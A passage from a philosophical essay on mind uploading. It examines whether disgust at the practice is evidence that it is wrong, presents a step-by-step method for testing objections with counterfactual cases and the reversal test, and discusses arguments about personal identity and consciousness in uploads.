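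To find out whether disgust also affects judgement, psychologists have made people feel disgust unrelated to the act they are judging. They have hypnotised participants to feel disgust whenever they read an innocuous word, exposed them to a foul smell, shown them a film clip involving human faeces, or had them work in a filthy room. In several of these studies, the participants who felt disgust rated various acts as more wrong than other participants did.

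May objects that the ratings were only slightly harsher. In one comparison from the hypnosis study, the average rating of wrongness was 2.7 out of 100 without the trigger and 14 with it. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but both averages are at the "not wrong" end of the scale. The experiments therefore give no good evidence that disgust turns approval into condemnation. May compares the effect to that of hard-to-read print, which makes people slightly less likely to accept simple statements about geography. Other factors, such as intent, have a much larger effect on moral ratings. In a 2008 experiment by Fiery Cushman, participants read about a welder called Jenny, and the average rating moved from one end of the scale to the other depending on whether she intended to burn her partner's hand.

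Landy and Goodwin combined 50 published and unpublished studies of this kind and found an average effect of only 0.11 standard deviations. If ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the disgusted group would judge more harshly than one from the comparison group about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The effect was strongest in studies that used tastes and smells. There were also signs that studies finding an effect were more likely to be published, and correcting for this reduced the estimate to −0.01, effectively zero. Landy and Goodwin regard even 0.11 as an upper limit, because many of the studies had other flaws that could have inflated the result.

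People who are easily disgusted tend to make harsher moral judgements. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, analysed 512 results from 72,443 people and found an average correlation of 0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation. Like the Helsinki group's link between sexual disgust and disapproval of uploading, this correlation leaves the cause uncertain. Landy and Goodwin suggest that people who judge harshly may notice dog mess and other people's body odour more, and so feel disgust more often. Political conservatism might also make people both more easily disgusted and harsher in their judgements.

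May concludes that disgust isn't part of how people ordinarily reach moral judgements. He compares its small influence to a slip of the tongue. A speaker may say "you did good" because she is tired, even though she knows the word should be "well". He accepts that people can be justified in a moral belief they can't explain, just as they can recognise a grammatical sentence without knowing the rule, but he argues that this understanding doesn't come from disgust.

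This conclusion goes further than the experiments allow. The experiments show that a bad smell in the room, which sensible people should ignore, barely affects what people think of an unrelated act. Kass is talking about revulsion at the act itself, which might have a much larger influence. That is hard to test, because researchers would have to change how disgusting cloning or uploading seems without changing anything morally relevant about it. Replacing the needle with a capsule in the Helsinki story was a small step in that direction.

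### What a debunking argument can do

Someone who thinks that opposition to uploading is mere squeamishness might offer a debunking argument. Applied to an opponent called Anna, it runs as follows:

1. Disgust produced Anna's belief that uploading is wrong.
2. Disgust does not track the truth in cases like this, because Anna would have felt it whether or not uploading was wrong.
3. So Anna's belief is unjustified.

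The conclusion follows only if Anna has no separate reason for her belief.

The first premise is harder to establish than it looks. The results that count against Kass also count against his critics, because if disgust rarely produces moral judgements, it probably didn't produce Anna's. A critic who accepts those results but still thinks disgust produced her judgement would need evidence about Anna in particular. If she gives up each reason when somebody answers it but stays just as certain, that would be some evidence that the reasons didn't convince her.

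The second premise also needs evidence. Kelly's evolutionary history shows that disgust did not arise to detect wrongdoing, but a response can be useful for something it didn't evolve to do. The critic has to show that disgust is unreliable about practices like uploading, and an account of why our ancestors avoided rotten meat doesn't show that.

If both premises are true and Anna has no other reason to think uploading is wrong, she should stop being confident that it is, but she hasn't learned that it is permissible. Similarly, a broken thermometer that reads 40 degrees gives a mother no reason to think either that her child has a fever or that the child is well.

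The same argument works against enthusiasm for uploading that comes only from a fear of death. Kass makes a similar argument against people who are calm about cloning. He says that films, cartoons and jokes have accustomed them to the idea, and he quotes Dostoyevsky's Raskolnikov saying that man gets used to everything. People can get used to bad practices as well as good ones, so a practice that no longer shocks anyone may still be harmful.

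Nussbaum's account of disgust may fit some supporters of uploading better than its opponents. If disgust expresses a wish to escape our animal nature, leaving the body behind would satisfy that wish more completely than almost any other proposal. Midgley made this accusation against the physicist Freeman Dyson, who had speculated that life might one day abandon flesh and blood for a sentient computer. She asked whether fear and hatred of the flesh could go any further. But an accusation about Dyson's motives doesn't show that his arguments are wrong.

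### How far the feeling should move a belief

Repugnance is evidence of wrongdoing only if people feel it more often towards wrong practices than harmless ones. The evidence is stronger when the difference between these two rates is larger. Nobody has measured them, so the following numbers are illustrative.

Suppose that 300 of every 1,000 new practices are wrong, so that before anyone reacts the probability that a given practice is wrong is 0.30. Suppose also that people feel repugnance towards 80 per cent of the wrong practices and 60 per cent of the harmless ones. They will then recoil from 240 wrong practices and 420 harmless ones, a total of 660. Of these, 240 are wrong, or about 36 per cent. Written as a formula, the calculation is:

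(0.80 × 0.30) ÷ (0.80 × 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.70) = 0.24 ÷ 0.66 ≈ 0.36

Learning that people find a practice repugnant therefore raises the probability that it is wrong from 0.30 to 0.36. That is a reason to look more closely, but not nearly enough to justify a ban. If the other numbers stay the same, the result changes a good deal with how often harmless practices repel people.

| Harmless practices that repel people | Probability that a repugnant practice is wrong |
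|---|---|
| 10% | 0.77 |
| 20% | 0.63 |
| 40% | 0.46 |
| 60% | 0.36 |
| 80% | 0.30 |

In the last row the two rates are equal, so repugnance doesn't change the probability that a practice is wrong. Kass's examples are relevant only to how often wrong practices repel people. Even if every wrong practice repelled people, repugnance would be weak evidence of wrongness as long as most harmless practices also repelled them.

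Organ transplants and in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, suggest that harmless medical practices can repel people fairly often. A heart transplant involves a corpse, blood and an opened chest, which commonly trigger disgust. Most people now admire the operation if the donor or the family agreed to it. IVF also met strong moral opposition. In the early 1970s Kass himself argued that making babies without sex would weaken biological parenthood's support for marriage. By 1998, he reported, the United States had over 200 assisted reproduction clinics.

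Kass would rightly object to counting IVF as a false alarm merely because people have accepted it. We need other grounds for deciding whether IVF is harmless, such as how the children and their parents have fared. Someone who believes that destroying spare embryos is killing will not count IVF as harmless, and so will arrive at a different rate of false alarms.

Two famous cases, transplants and IVF, can't establish how often harmless practices provoke disgust. People remember them because opinion about them changed so much, while practices that disgusted everyone and disappeared have few defenders left to argue that they were harmless. The rate also depends on which practices we count. Spectacles and telephones repelled hardly anyone, so the rate may be low for harmless inventions in general. It is probably much higher for procedures that open the body or replace part of it, which are the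 better comparison for uploading. If so, disgust at the thought of a scanned brain or an emptied skull is weak evidence that uploading is wrong.

Kass would say that his argument rests on the repugnance of humankind, not one person's. Many people's reactions would be stronger evidence than one person's if they were independent. If each person has an 80 per cent chance of recoiling from something wrong and a 60 per cent chance of recoiling from something that isn't, ten independent people who all recoil would raise the probability that it is wrong from 0.30 to 0.88. But people who share the same evolved responses and have seen the same films don't react independently, and if one cause explains all ten reactions, together they are only slightly stronger evidence than one.

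Uploading may not provoke widespread repugnance. The Helsinki participants who rated how disgusting Henry's self-experiment was gave it an average score well below the midpoint. A follower of Kass who treats repugnance as evidence that a practice is wrong must also treat its absence as evidence that the practice is not wrong, and so must count this mild reaction in Henry's favour. In the illustrative example, a practice that does not repel people has only about a 0.18 probability of being wrong.

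A person can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose a woman reads that an uploading clinic lies to its patients about the risks. She judges the clinic to be doing wrong because of the lies, and she now feels sick at the thought of it. Her nausea came from reading about the lies, so it gives her no further reason to think the clinic is doing wrong. If the story turns out to be false, she should change her mind even if she still feels sick.

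## How to test an objection for a reason behind the feeling

Someone who objects to uploading can look for a reason behind her objection by changing the facts of a case and watching what happens to her verdict. The procedure has six steps:

1. Write the objection as premises and a conclusion, saying whom the act wrongs and how.
2. Remove the feature that supposedly makes the act wrong, and see whether the verdict goes.
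3. Keep that feature, take away the uploading, and see whether the verdict stays.
4. Ask whether a change in the opposite direction would make things better.
5. Describe the case again without vivid detail.
6. Run the same tests on one's own approval.

We grant identity throughout, so "the patient died" is not an available answer.

### Writing the objection as an argument

Suppose a woman called Ruth reads about a clinic that uploaded a patient after telling her that no treatment could save her. A treatment existed, and the clinic knew it. The patient is now alive and content in a computer. Ruth says that what the clinic did was horrible. Written as an argument, her objection might be:

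1. The clinic lied to the patient about her other options.
2. The patient agreed to upload only because she believed the lie.
3. Anyone who gets a patient to agree to a procedure by lying about her options wrongs her.
4. So the clinic wronged the patient.

The third premise doesn't mention uploading, so Ruth can check it against other cases. If she had written "putting a mind in a computer is wrong", she would only have restated her conclusion. Words like "dehumanising" need to be made more specific before anyone can test them. Ruth might mean that the patient can no longer feel affection, or that the clinic now treats the patient as property, and different facts would disprove each claim.

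Some objections don't name anyone who suffers. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, mention giving 26 students a story about a woman who cuts up an old national flag and cleans her bathroom with it. About a quarter called this morally wrong, explaining that people owe the flag respect as a symbol of the country's history. The students had stated a principle that applies to more than flags, even if others can dispute it. Many religious objections to uploading also state a disputable but general principle. The first step identifies only objectors who can say no more than that the act is just wrong.

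### Removing the feature, then removing the uploading

In the second step, Ruth imagines that the clinic told the truth and the patient still chose to upload. If Ruth no longer objects, the lie probably explains her objection. If she still objects, something else bothers her as well.

In the third step, she brings back the lie and replaces the upload with an operation, perhaps to implant an artificial heart. If she objects to this too, she is applying her principle consistently. If she doesn't, either the lie was not her real reason or it matters only when combined with something about uploading.

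The two cases in each comparison should differ in only one feature. The patient, her illness, the chance of success and the quality of her later life should stay the same. If the operation gives her two more years and the upload gives her two hundred, Ruth may be reacting to the difference in years.

Combining the two changes produces four cases. Suppose Ruth rates how wrong the clinic's conduct is in each, from 0 (not wrong at all) to 10 (as wrong as anything could be). These ratings are invented to illustrate the method.

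| | Patient told the truth | Patient deceived | Difference deceit makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Upload | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Difference uploading makes | 4 | 3 | |

Deceit makes Ruth's rating of surgery 6 points worse and her rating of uploading 5 points worse. Her objection to deceit therefore holds whether or not anyone uploads, and she could defend it to someone who finds uploading delightful. But she also rates uploading 4 points worse than surgery when the clinic is honest, and 3 points worse when it lies. The lie can't explain that difference, because each comparison is between two honest clinics or two lying ones, so Ruth still needs another reason for those 3 to 4 points. She would be wrong to cite the lie as her reason for opposing all uploading, but a critic would be just as wrong to dismiss her whole objection because part of it has no support yet.

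The unexplained points may come from something other than squeamishness, because surgery and uploading differ in more than one way. The surgical patient keeps her body and can leave the hospital, while the uploaded patient depends on whoever runs the computer. Ruth can test these differences separately. She could imagine an honest upload in which the patient owns the computer and nobody else can alter or switch off the program. Suppose her rating then drops from 4 to 1. Other people's power over the patient would account for 3 of the 4 points. Ruth could write a new premise about that power and take it through the first three steps, asking, for example, what she thinks of a nursing home that keeps its residents' door keys.

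### The reversal test

Some objections concern the kind of world uploading would create rather than a particular act. Ruth's brother Daniel thinks uploading would let people live too long. He may be right, or he may simply prefer the length of life he is used to. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) offers a way to find out. It defines status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it keeps things as they are.

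Bostrom and Ord's evidence that this bias is common includes a survey of electricity customers in California. One group had much more reliable service than the other, and the researchers asked both to choose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with more reliable service, 60.2 per cent chose what they already had, and only 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the group with less reliable service, 58.3 per cent chose to keep it and 5.8 per cent chose the more reliable service. Bostrom and Ord admit that any single study like this has other possible explanations, but they think the evidence as a whole points to a widespread bias.

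The reversal test applies when someone believes that increasing some quantity would make things worse overall. We ask her whether decreasing it would make things better. If she thinks a decrease would also make things worse, she is claiming that the present level is better than the levels just above and below it. For most quantities, only a few of the possible values are better than their neighbors, so it would be a coincidence if the present value were one of them. She therefore has to explain why it is, and if she can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

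Suppose people now live to 80 and uploading would give them another 20 years. Daniel says 100 years is too long, because people would grow stale and the old would keep their jobs and power. We ask him whether it would be better if everyone died at 60. His reasons seem to favour this, since people would have less time to grow stale and would give up their jobs sooner. If he says 60 would be worse, he has to explain why 80 is better than both 60 and 100.

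Bostrom and Ord describe how the President's Council on Bioethics came close to asking itself this question. In a report with a foreword by Kass, the Council worried that much longer lives might be worth less. It added that it would not want shorter lives and did not consider the present average ideal, but it did not pursue the problem it had raised.

Daniel could give any of four replies, which Bostrom and Ord discuss mainly in terms of higher intelligence. The first is that evolution has already found the best value, as it probably has for the size of the heart relative to the body. But evolution favours traits that spread genes, and those need not make for good lives. The second is that the change would be too disruptive, because people have planned pensions and careers around shorter lives. Americans have the same kind of reason not to adopt the metric system, even if it is better. Daniel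 would have to compare a one-time disruption with a lasting benefit. The third is that the change is too risky. Bostrom and Ord answer that unexpected results can be good as well as bad, so uncertainty favours leaving things alone only if the expected losses are larger than the expected gains.

The fourth reply assumes that we should benefit people who exist or will exist anyway, and have no reason to create new people with better lives. On that view, a change that turns someone into a different person may not benefit her. Daniel can't use this reply here because he has granted that the uploaded person is the same person.

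### The double reversal test

Daniel might still insist that the costs and risks of longer lives outweigh the benefits. Bostrom and Ord designed a second test for this kind of dispute. They imagine that a chemical gets into the water supply and will cause everyone mild brain damage. Scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to make up for it, and people clearly seem to have good reason to take it. Years later the chemical starts to disappear. As people recover from the damage, the therapy will leave them cleverer than they were before the accident. Nobody would want to poison the water again to prevent this. But if it is good to let people end up cleverer, it seems equally good to make them cleverer when there was never any poison.

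In a version about uploading, pollution threatens to shorten every life from 80 years to 60. Engineers can upload people when their bodies fail and give each of them 20 more years in a computer, so that a life still lasts 80 years. Suppose Daniel thinks they should. Decades later the pollution clears and bodies again last 80 years, so with the 20 years in a computer, a life will now last 100. Should the government switch people off early, or put the pollution back, to keep the total at 80?

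If Daniel says no, he has accepted a world in which people live for 80 years in their bodies and 20 in a computer. Offering uploads where there had never been pollution would produce the same world, so he has a strong reason to think that offering them there would be good too. He can't easily appeal to costs and risks, because he already took them into account when he decided that lives should not go back to 80 years.

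Daniel could refuse at the first stage and say that people should accept death at 60 rather than spend twenty years in a computer. The later stages then don't apply to him, but his answer shows that the length of life was not his main objection. He dislikes life in a computer, so he has to return to the first step and say what is wrong with living that way.

Both tests apply only to quantities that can rise or fall, such as years of life, and uploading one person is not such a quantity. Their results are less definite for very large changes. It would be odd if the best lifespan were exactly 80 years, but much less odd if it lay somewhere between 80 and 8,000. The tests also don't always favour change. Bostrom and Ord think people could reasonably decline to make everyone four inches taller, since buildings and clothes would no longer fit and nobody would clearly gain. Clarke (2016) argues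 that Bostrom and Ord overlook one way of meeting the burden of proof and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they suppose.

The tests also deal only with consequences. Bostrom and Ord leave open whether some acts are wrong regardless of their results, so the tests don't answer Ruth's objection to the lying clinic. She would pass the reversal test anyway. She thinks more lying to patients would be worse and less would be better, so she isn't defending the present amount.

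### Describing the case without vivid detail

The wording of a case can change people's choices even when the facts stay the same. Bostrom and Ord describe an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in which participants chose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One response would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of these participants, 72 per cent chose the certain option. A second group read the same options described in terms of deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die. Only 22 per cent of this group chose the certain option. Training doesn't remove the effect, since in another study physicians' preferences between surgery and radiation for lung cancer depended on whether they read about survival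 or mortality.

Moravec's story of a robot surgeon who empties a skull layer by layer is hard to read calmly. A flat version might read, "A machine takes over the functions of the patient's brain in stages while she is awake. She feels no pain, and her body does not survive." If Ruth's rating of an honest upload falls from 4 to 1 when she reads the flat version, most of the 4 points came from the picture in her head.

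*How Wise Is Repugnance?*, a blog post about Kass's essay, accuses him of trying to anger his readers with phrases such as "Frankensteinian hubris" when they would judge better calmly. It suggests discounting repugnance when the thing is unfamiliar, when it involves bodily fluids or the inside of the body, when other people encourage the feeling, and when people easily get used to the thing. Uploading meets the first two conditions. The last is a less reliable sign, since people get used to bad things too.

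Flat language can also mislead. "The client transitioned to a new platform" leaves out whether she wanted to go. A vivid account of a patient pounding on the door of the operating room is upsetting partly because she was trying to leave, and a fair redescription has to keep that fact. So when Ruth's verdict changes with the wording, she should ask what she noticed in the vivid version and missed in the flat one. If she can name a fact, she should add it to the flat version in plain words and judge again. If she can name only a sound or a smell, she has less reason to trust her verdict on the vivid one.

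### Testing one's own approval

Ruth's friend Ben loves science fiction and approves of uploading. He offers to help her examine her objection, but he should test his own view the same way. His argument might be that the patient agreed to the upload and is better off, so the clinic did nothing wrong. First he supposes that she didn't agree. If he still approves, he is relying only on her being better off. Next he replaces the upload with surgery and asks whether a surgeon may operate on a competent patient who has refused, as long as the operation helps her. If he says no, he doesn't accept the principle behind his approval of uploading.

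The table of four cases can reveal favouritism towards uploading as well as squeamishness about it. Suppose Ben agrees with Ruth that deceiving a surgical patient rates a 6, but gives only a 3 to the clinic that lied to a patient about uploading. He is judging the upload clinic more leniently than the surgeon, and he needs a reason for the 3-point difference, just as Ruth does for hers.

Bostrom and Ord note that their opponents could accuse enthusiasts of a bias towards whatever is new. Ben can check whether he has this bias by imagining that uploading is a fifty-year-old procedure with the same results and risks, offered by a company he finds dull. He can also replace "digital paradise" with "a program on a company's computers, which the company can pause", and see whether he is still as keen.

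### Features that matter only in combination

The second and third steps can give the wrong answer if we assume that each feature adds a fixed amount of wrongness wherever it occurs. Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, criticised arguments that depend on this assumption. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, illustrates the problem with an example from the philosopher James Rachels. In one case, a man drowns his young cousin. In the other, he arrives meaning to drown the cousin, finds him already drowning, and stands by until he is dead. The two men seem equally bad. Rachels concluded that whether someone kills or lets die makes no moral difference in itself, so it can't make one when a doctor ends a patient's life or lets her die.

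That conclusion follows only if a feature that makes no difference in one pair of cases makes no difference in any other. Brown gives everyday counterexamples. A team of brilliant footballers who ignore each other may lose to a mediocre team that plays together, and tasty ingredients can make a disgusting dish. Moral features may combine in similar ways.

If wrongness simply added up in Ruth's table, the deceitful upload would score 10, with 4 for uploading and 6 for deceit. She gave it 9. The one-point gap means little, since her ratings are rough and the scale stops at 10. The problem is more serious for Tom, who objects to uploads in which the manufacturer keeps a secret override code. He rates these 8, an upload without an override 0, and an artificial knee with a secret override 1. According to the third step, the override isn't his reason, because his rating drops from 8 to 1 when the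 override is in a knee instead of an upload.

But Tom may have a good reason to treat the two overrides differently, since the one on an upload gives the manufacturer control of what a person thinks rather than just control of a knee. His principle is that nobody should have a secret power to change another person's mind. To test it, we need a case that has all the same features but doesn't involve uploading, such as a drug that lets a doctor secretly rewrite a patient's beliefs. If Tom condemns the doctor as well, his objection is principled.

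Anyone could get around the third step by claiming that a feature matters only in combination with uploading, so the claim needs some support. Tom can explain why the combination matters, and his explanation also applies to cases that don't involve computers. If Ruth says that an honest upload is wrong because of something she can't describe that happens only in uploads, she hasn't yet given a reason.

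### People who run out of reasons

The procedure relies on people saying what they think and accepting the facts of the case for the sake of argument. A long dispute in psychology suggests that they often do neither. It began when *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000) described people who stuck to a moral judgement even though they could not give a reason for it.

The best-known story in the study concerns Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who have sex once while travelling together. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. The researchers interviewed 31 students at the University of Virginia. When a student condemned the siblings, the interviewer played devil's advocate by pointing to the parts of the story that ruled out pregnancy or harm. At first 20 per cent of the students said that what the siblings did was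 acceptable, and by the end only 32 per cent did. Haidt later wrote that many people end up saying something like "I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong". He concluded that a flash of revulsion produces the judgement and that people look for reasons afterwards.

If that is right, many objections to uploading could also be revulsion that people justify afterward. But the study is weak evidence for such a broad claim. *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (2017) points out that the study had not been published in a peer-reviewed journal or directly replicated.

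Royzman and colleagues suspected that the students did have reasons, because they did not believe the story. They asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of it were, from 0 to 100. The claim that the siblings would keep their secret averaged 83. The claim that their relationship would not suffer averaged only 25, and the claim that there would be no bad consequences for the siblings or those close to them averaged 20.

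In a second study, the researchers interviewed 28 students, and 21 condemned the siblings. An interviewer told 19 of the 21 that no harm had occurred or would occur, and none of them changed their verdict. Fifteen of the 21 chose a statement that they had no strong reason but just felt the act was wrong, which looks like dumbfounding. Yet all 21 said they could not believe the act would have no bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency to 17 of them, all 17 agreed that they had been wrong to drop their reasons. Most said they had felt pressured or thought they were supposed to answer as if nobody got hurt.

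Some interviewees had given up reasons that the interviewer had not answered. They had said that the act *could* have harmed the siblings, and the absence of actual harm doesn't refute that. A drunk driver who gets home safely has still done wrong, because he might have killed someone.

Royzman and colleagues then tried to count the people who really had no reason. Over several weeks, 53 students judged the siblings, said whether they could believe that no harm resulted, and said whether breaking a moral rule for fun is wrong even when it harms nobody. Only 14 both accepted that the act was harmless and thought that harmless acts are acceptable. Four of those 14 had nevertheless condemned the siblings, so the researchers interviewed them. One withdrew her verdict, another withdrew her principle, and a third said he had only been reporting what society thinks. The fourth was the only one of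 the 53 students who was dumbfounded.

This result matters a good deal for uploading, because we ask people to accept something much stranger than a harmless night in a cabin. A man may agree to assume that the uploaded person is the same person and still picture a corpse and a recording that talks. If he then condemns the upload and can't explain why, his reason may be that somebody died, which he has dropped because the rules of the exercise forbid it. So the interviewer should ask him directly whether he can believe that the patient survived, and make it easy to say no. The interviewer should also ask whether he believes assurances that the company will never abuse its power. If he doesn't, he has a reason to worry about real uploading, though he hasn't yet found a fault in the case as described.

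### Reasons that people invent afterwards

Royzman and colleagues may have been too lenient in deciding who had a reason. A student who already thinks the siblings did wrong may infer that they must come to harm, then give that harm as her reason. The researchers accept that this could happen, but reply that a person who sincerely believes in the harm still has a reason to condemn the act.

McHugh, McGann and colleagues object in *Reasons or Rationalisations* that agreeing with a reason on a questionnaire doesn't show that a person's judgement rests on it. They wanted participants to come up with the reason themselves and apply it consistently elsewhere. In their first study, they asked for reasons right after the story and counted participants as having a reason only if they wrote it themselves and later endorsed it. In the second, they added three questions to check whether participants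 applied their concern about harm to other situations. Few people did all of this, and in both studies some admitted that they had no reason.

They also criticise the count of one in 53. The count was four before the interviews, which is significantly more than zero. Royzman and colleagues had argued that dumbfounding comes from social pressure, but in the interviews they pressured the four students to be consistent.

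How common dumbfounding is depends heavily on what counts as a reason. *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2017) reports two studies in which 20 and 16 per cent of participants admitted to having no reason. The figures rise to 32 and 24 per cent if we include people who only declared that the act was wrong. But a bare declaration may be shorthand for a rule. In the interviews by Royzman and colleagues, six students began with statements such as "It's immoral", and all six could say more when the interviewer asked. Condemning an act without any reason seems to be a real but fairly uncommon response, and you can't reliably identify it from a single awkward conversation.

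We can guard against invented reasons in two ways. The first is to collect the answers at different times. Royzman and colleagues waited four weeks between asking for the verdict and asking about harm, partly to make participants less likely to adjust one answer to justify the other. Ruth could rate the four clinic cases on separate days without looking at her earlier ratings. The second is to use the third step of the procedure, because a reason invented to defend one verdict often fails in the next case. If Ruth says that uploading is wrong because it uses too much electricity, we can ask whether she also objects to aluminium smelters, which use a lot of electricity too.

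A reason invented after the feeling can still be a good one. Suppose Ruth recoils from the clinic and thinks of the lie ten minutes later. The patient's right to the truth doesn't depend on when Ruth thought of it. The timing matters only for a debunking argument, which has to show what caused her verdict.

### When no reason turns up

Suppose Ruth has been through every step and still can't explain the last point she gives to an honest upload. Her objection is unsupported for now, but it could still be true. A tourist may feel that a bridge is unsafe without being able to say why. If an engineer looks at it for five minutes and sees nothing wrong, the tourist's claim still has no support, but the bridge may have a crack on the far side. If a team of engineers spends a month on it and finds nothing, the tourist should conclude that it is probably sound. Similarly, an unexplained objection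 to uploading should carry less weight the longer and more competently people search for the reason behind it without finding one.

In the meantime, Ruth has no argument to offer anyone who doesn't share her feeling. That puts her in a poor position to demand a ban, because she couldn't tell people why they should give up something they want. She can still say that she is uneasy and ask others to help her work out why.

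Lacewing notes that psychologists used to treat emotion mainly as a source of error but now see unconscious, emotionally charged processes as central to thinking in general. A hunch that someone can't explain is more trustworthy if the person has dealt with similar cases and found out how they ended. Nobody has such experience with uploading, but some people have it with parts of the problem. If a fraud investigator feels uneasy about an uploading company's sales pitch, the contract is worth rereading even if she can't say which clause bothers her.

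Ruth may also be struggling because someone has asked her the wrong question. Uhlmann and Zhu found that people were less likely to be dumbfounded when justifying a judgement about the character of someone who did something harmless but offensive than when justifying a judgement of the act itself. So if Ruth can't say what was wrong with an upload, it may help to ask what she thinks of the person who carried it out. She may answer that he seemed to enjoy having so much power over his patients, which we can investigate.

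The harm that waiting could do matters too. Destructive uploading can't be undone, so if a healthy forty-year-old is considering it and her doctor has a doubt he can't yet explain, a year's delay gives him time to explain it and does her little harm. But a dying patient might not survive the same delay.

Losing an argument also doesn't show that a person had no reason. The students who told an interviewer they had no strong reason did have one, but they gave it up when someone with more authority and a prepared case pressed them. We learn less from an objector's silence when her opponent is better at arguing. She should have time to think alone, and perhaps help from someone who shares her view, before anyone concludes that she has only a feeling.

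These tests apply to objections to what other people do. A patient who doesn't want to upload can refuse without passing any of them, just as a woman can turn down a marriage proposal without proving something is wrong with the man.

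## Objections that fall if the uploaded person survives

Ruth and Daniel examined their objections on the assumption that nobody had died. Without that assumption, many people would first object that destructive uploading kills the patient. This objection is principled, since anyone who makes it would also condemn a surgeon who killed a woman on the operating table and sent a perfect impostor home to her family. But it depends on the claim that the patient does not survive, and if that claim is false, the objection fails however good its principle. The same is true of the objections that an upload has no experiences and that a copy made beside a living original cannot be the original person.

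### The scan kills the patient and leaves a replica

Defenders of the biological view say that the scan kills the patient because it destroys the organism. Other philosophers reach the same conclusion without assuming that we are organisms. Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider argued in 2012 that a person who uploads probably does not survive. One of their worries is that an ordinary object moves along an unbroken path, whereas an uploaded person would have to vanish from a skull and appear in a computer that might be miles away.

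Goldwater (2021) argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that uploading a person is possible only if a mind is an abstract object rather than a concrete particular. A novel is abstract because it survives the burning of any one copy. The copy with your grandmother's notes in the margins is a concrete particular, so burning it destroys it even if a machine has reproduced it. Goldwater points out that if people were like novels, there could be as many instances of a person as there are copies of a book. He adds that the leading theories of identity rest on the assumption that the mind is concrete, so even someone who rejects the biological view may have reason to doubt that she would survive uploading.

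The best reply comes from Chalmers, who asks us to imagine replacing 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month with a silicon circuit that does exactly the same job. After 100 months the whole brain is silicon. The argument runs:

1. Each month, Dave is the same person as he was the month before.
2. If so, Dave after 100 months is the same person as Dave at the start.
3. So Dave survives.

Anyone who rejects the first premise has to say that one of the replacements killed the person. Chalmers then makes the replacements smaller, until the objector has to say that replacing a single neuron can kill someone. This is hard to accept, because we all lose neurons and survive.

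Chalmers then speeds the process up. If Dave survives when it takes years, it is hard to see why he would die if it took hours, minutes or seconds. At the limit, the machine replaces the whole brain at once, and Chalmers sees no obvious reason why this would kill Dave if the slower versions did not.

An objector can say that small changes add up, as when a man bleeds to death although losing any single drop would not kill him. In the same way, Dave might survive each month to a large degree and be gone by the end. Chalmers answers that our brains replace their matter over the years, so this reasoning would suggest that ordinary life is slowly killing us. He could add that the bleeding man gets weaker, while Dave works as well as ever. Someone who thinks Dave is an organism will not accept this reply, because a silicon brain is not alive however well it works.

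A pessimist about survival can also accept gradual uploading but reject the instant kind. If sailors replace a ship's planks one by one, they still have the same ship, but a shipyard that builds a duplicate from scratch has arguably built a new one. The half-replaced stages may be what preserves identity. Chalmers considers this the pessimist's best reply, and he would happily undergo gradual uploading himself.

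His argument therefore supports Moravec's procedure more strongly than it supports freezing and slicing a brain. Gradual replacement also eases the worries about continuity and transmission. As long as the new circuits stay in Dave's skull, nothing has to be sent elsewhere, and there is one working brain at every moment.

### The upload has no experiences

The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that running a program is never enough for thought. Agar (2011) retells Searle's best-known thought experiment in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*. Searle sits in a locked room with a huge rule book in English. People pass in papers covered in squiggles, and he uses the book to work out which squiggles to copy out and pass back. The squiggles he receives are Chinese questions, and his answers would convince any native speaker, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle thinks a computer is in the same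 position. *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* points out that Searle made the case more vivid than earlier ones by asking readers to imagine doing the computing themselves.

If Searle is right, an upload could describe the patient's wedding day well enough to make her husband cry, yet have no experience of remembering it. Agar says that uploading would then be like death for the patient, because it would end her experience.

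Chalmers uses gradual replacement to answer this objection too. He assumes that each new part behaves exactly as the old one did, so Dave says and does what he would have anyway. His consciousness could then disappear suddenly, fade out or stay. If it disappears suddenly, replacing one neuron or some even smaller part must have switched it off, which seems incredible. If it fades, at some stage Dave will see only in black and white, say, while sincerely insisting that the sunset is as red as ever. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that a conscious person could be so wrong about his own experience. He concludes that Dave's consciousness very probably stays. He adds that nobody understands how neurons produce consciousness, so not understanding how silicon could do it is no special reason for doubt.

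Agar thinks Dave could be wrong in this way. He compares gradual replacement to Alzheimer's disease in a patient whose electronic assistant supplies every name she has forgotten. A real patient would probably notice the assistant, but someone with implants might not notice hers. Because she could still do everything she used to, she would have no sign that her mind was shrinking. Asking her wouldn't help, because an upload would say it was conscious whether or not it was.

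The two philosophers disagree about whether someone can lose most of his experience without noticing. Some patients blinded by brain damage insist that they can see, so mistakes of this kind happen. But unlike Dave, those patients walk into furniture. His case is therefore stranger than any we know of, which favours Chalmers without proving him right. Chalmers's argument also assumes that a computer can reproduce what each part of the brain does. If some parts do something that no program can imitate, the replacements won't behave like the originals, and the argument doesn't apply.

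### A copy beside a living original

Suppose the clinic scans Dave without harming him and starts running the upload. The original, BioDave, is still alive, so it is natural to say that the upload, DigiDave, is someone else. Chalmers extends this into an argument against destructive uploading. If DigiDave isn't Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how destroying BioDave's body could make DigiDave Dave.

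One reply is that a person continues as whoever is most closely related to him afterwards. Dave continues as BioDave if BioDave is alive, and as DigiDave if not. This lets Dave survive destructive uploading, but it makes his survival depend on what happens to somebody else. If a nurse forgot to switch on the machine that destroys the body, DigiDave would not be Dave, even though nothing about DigiDave himself would be different.

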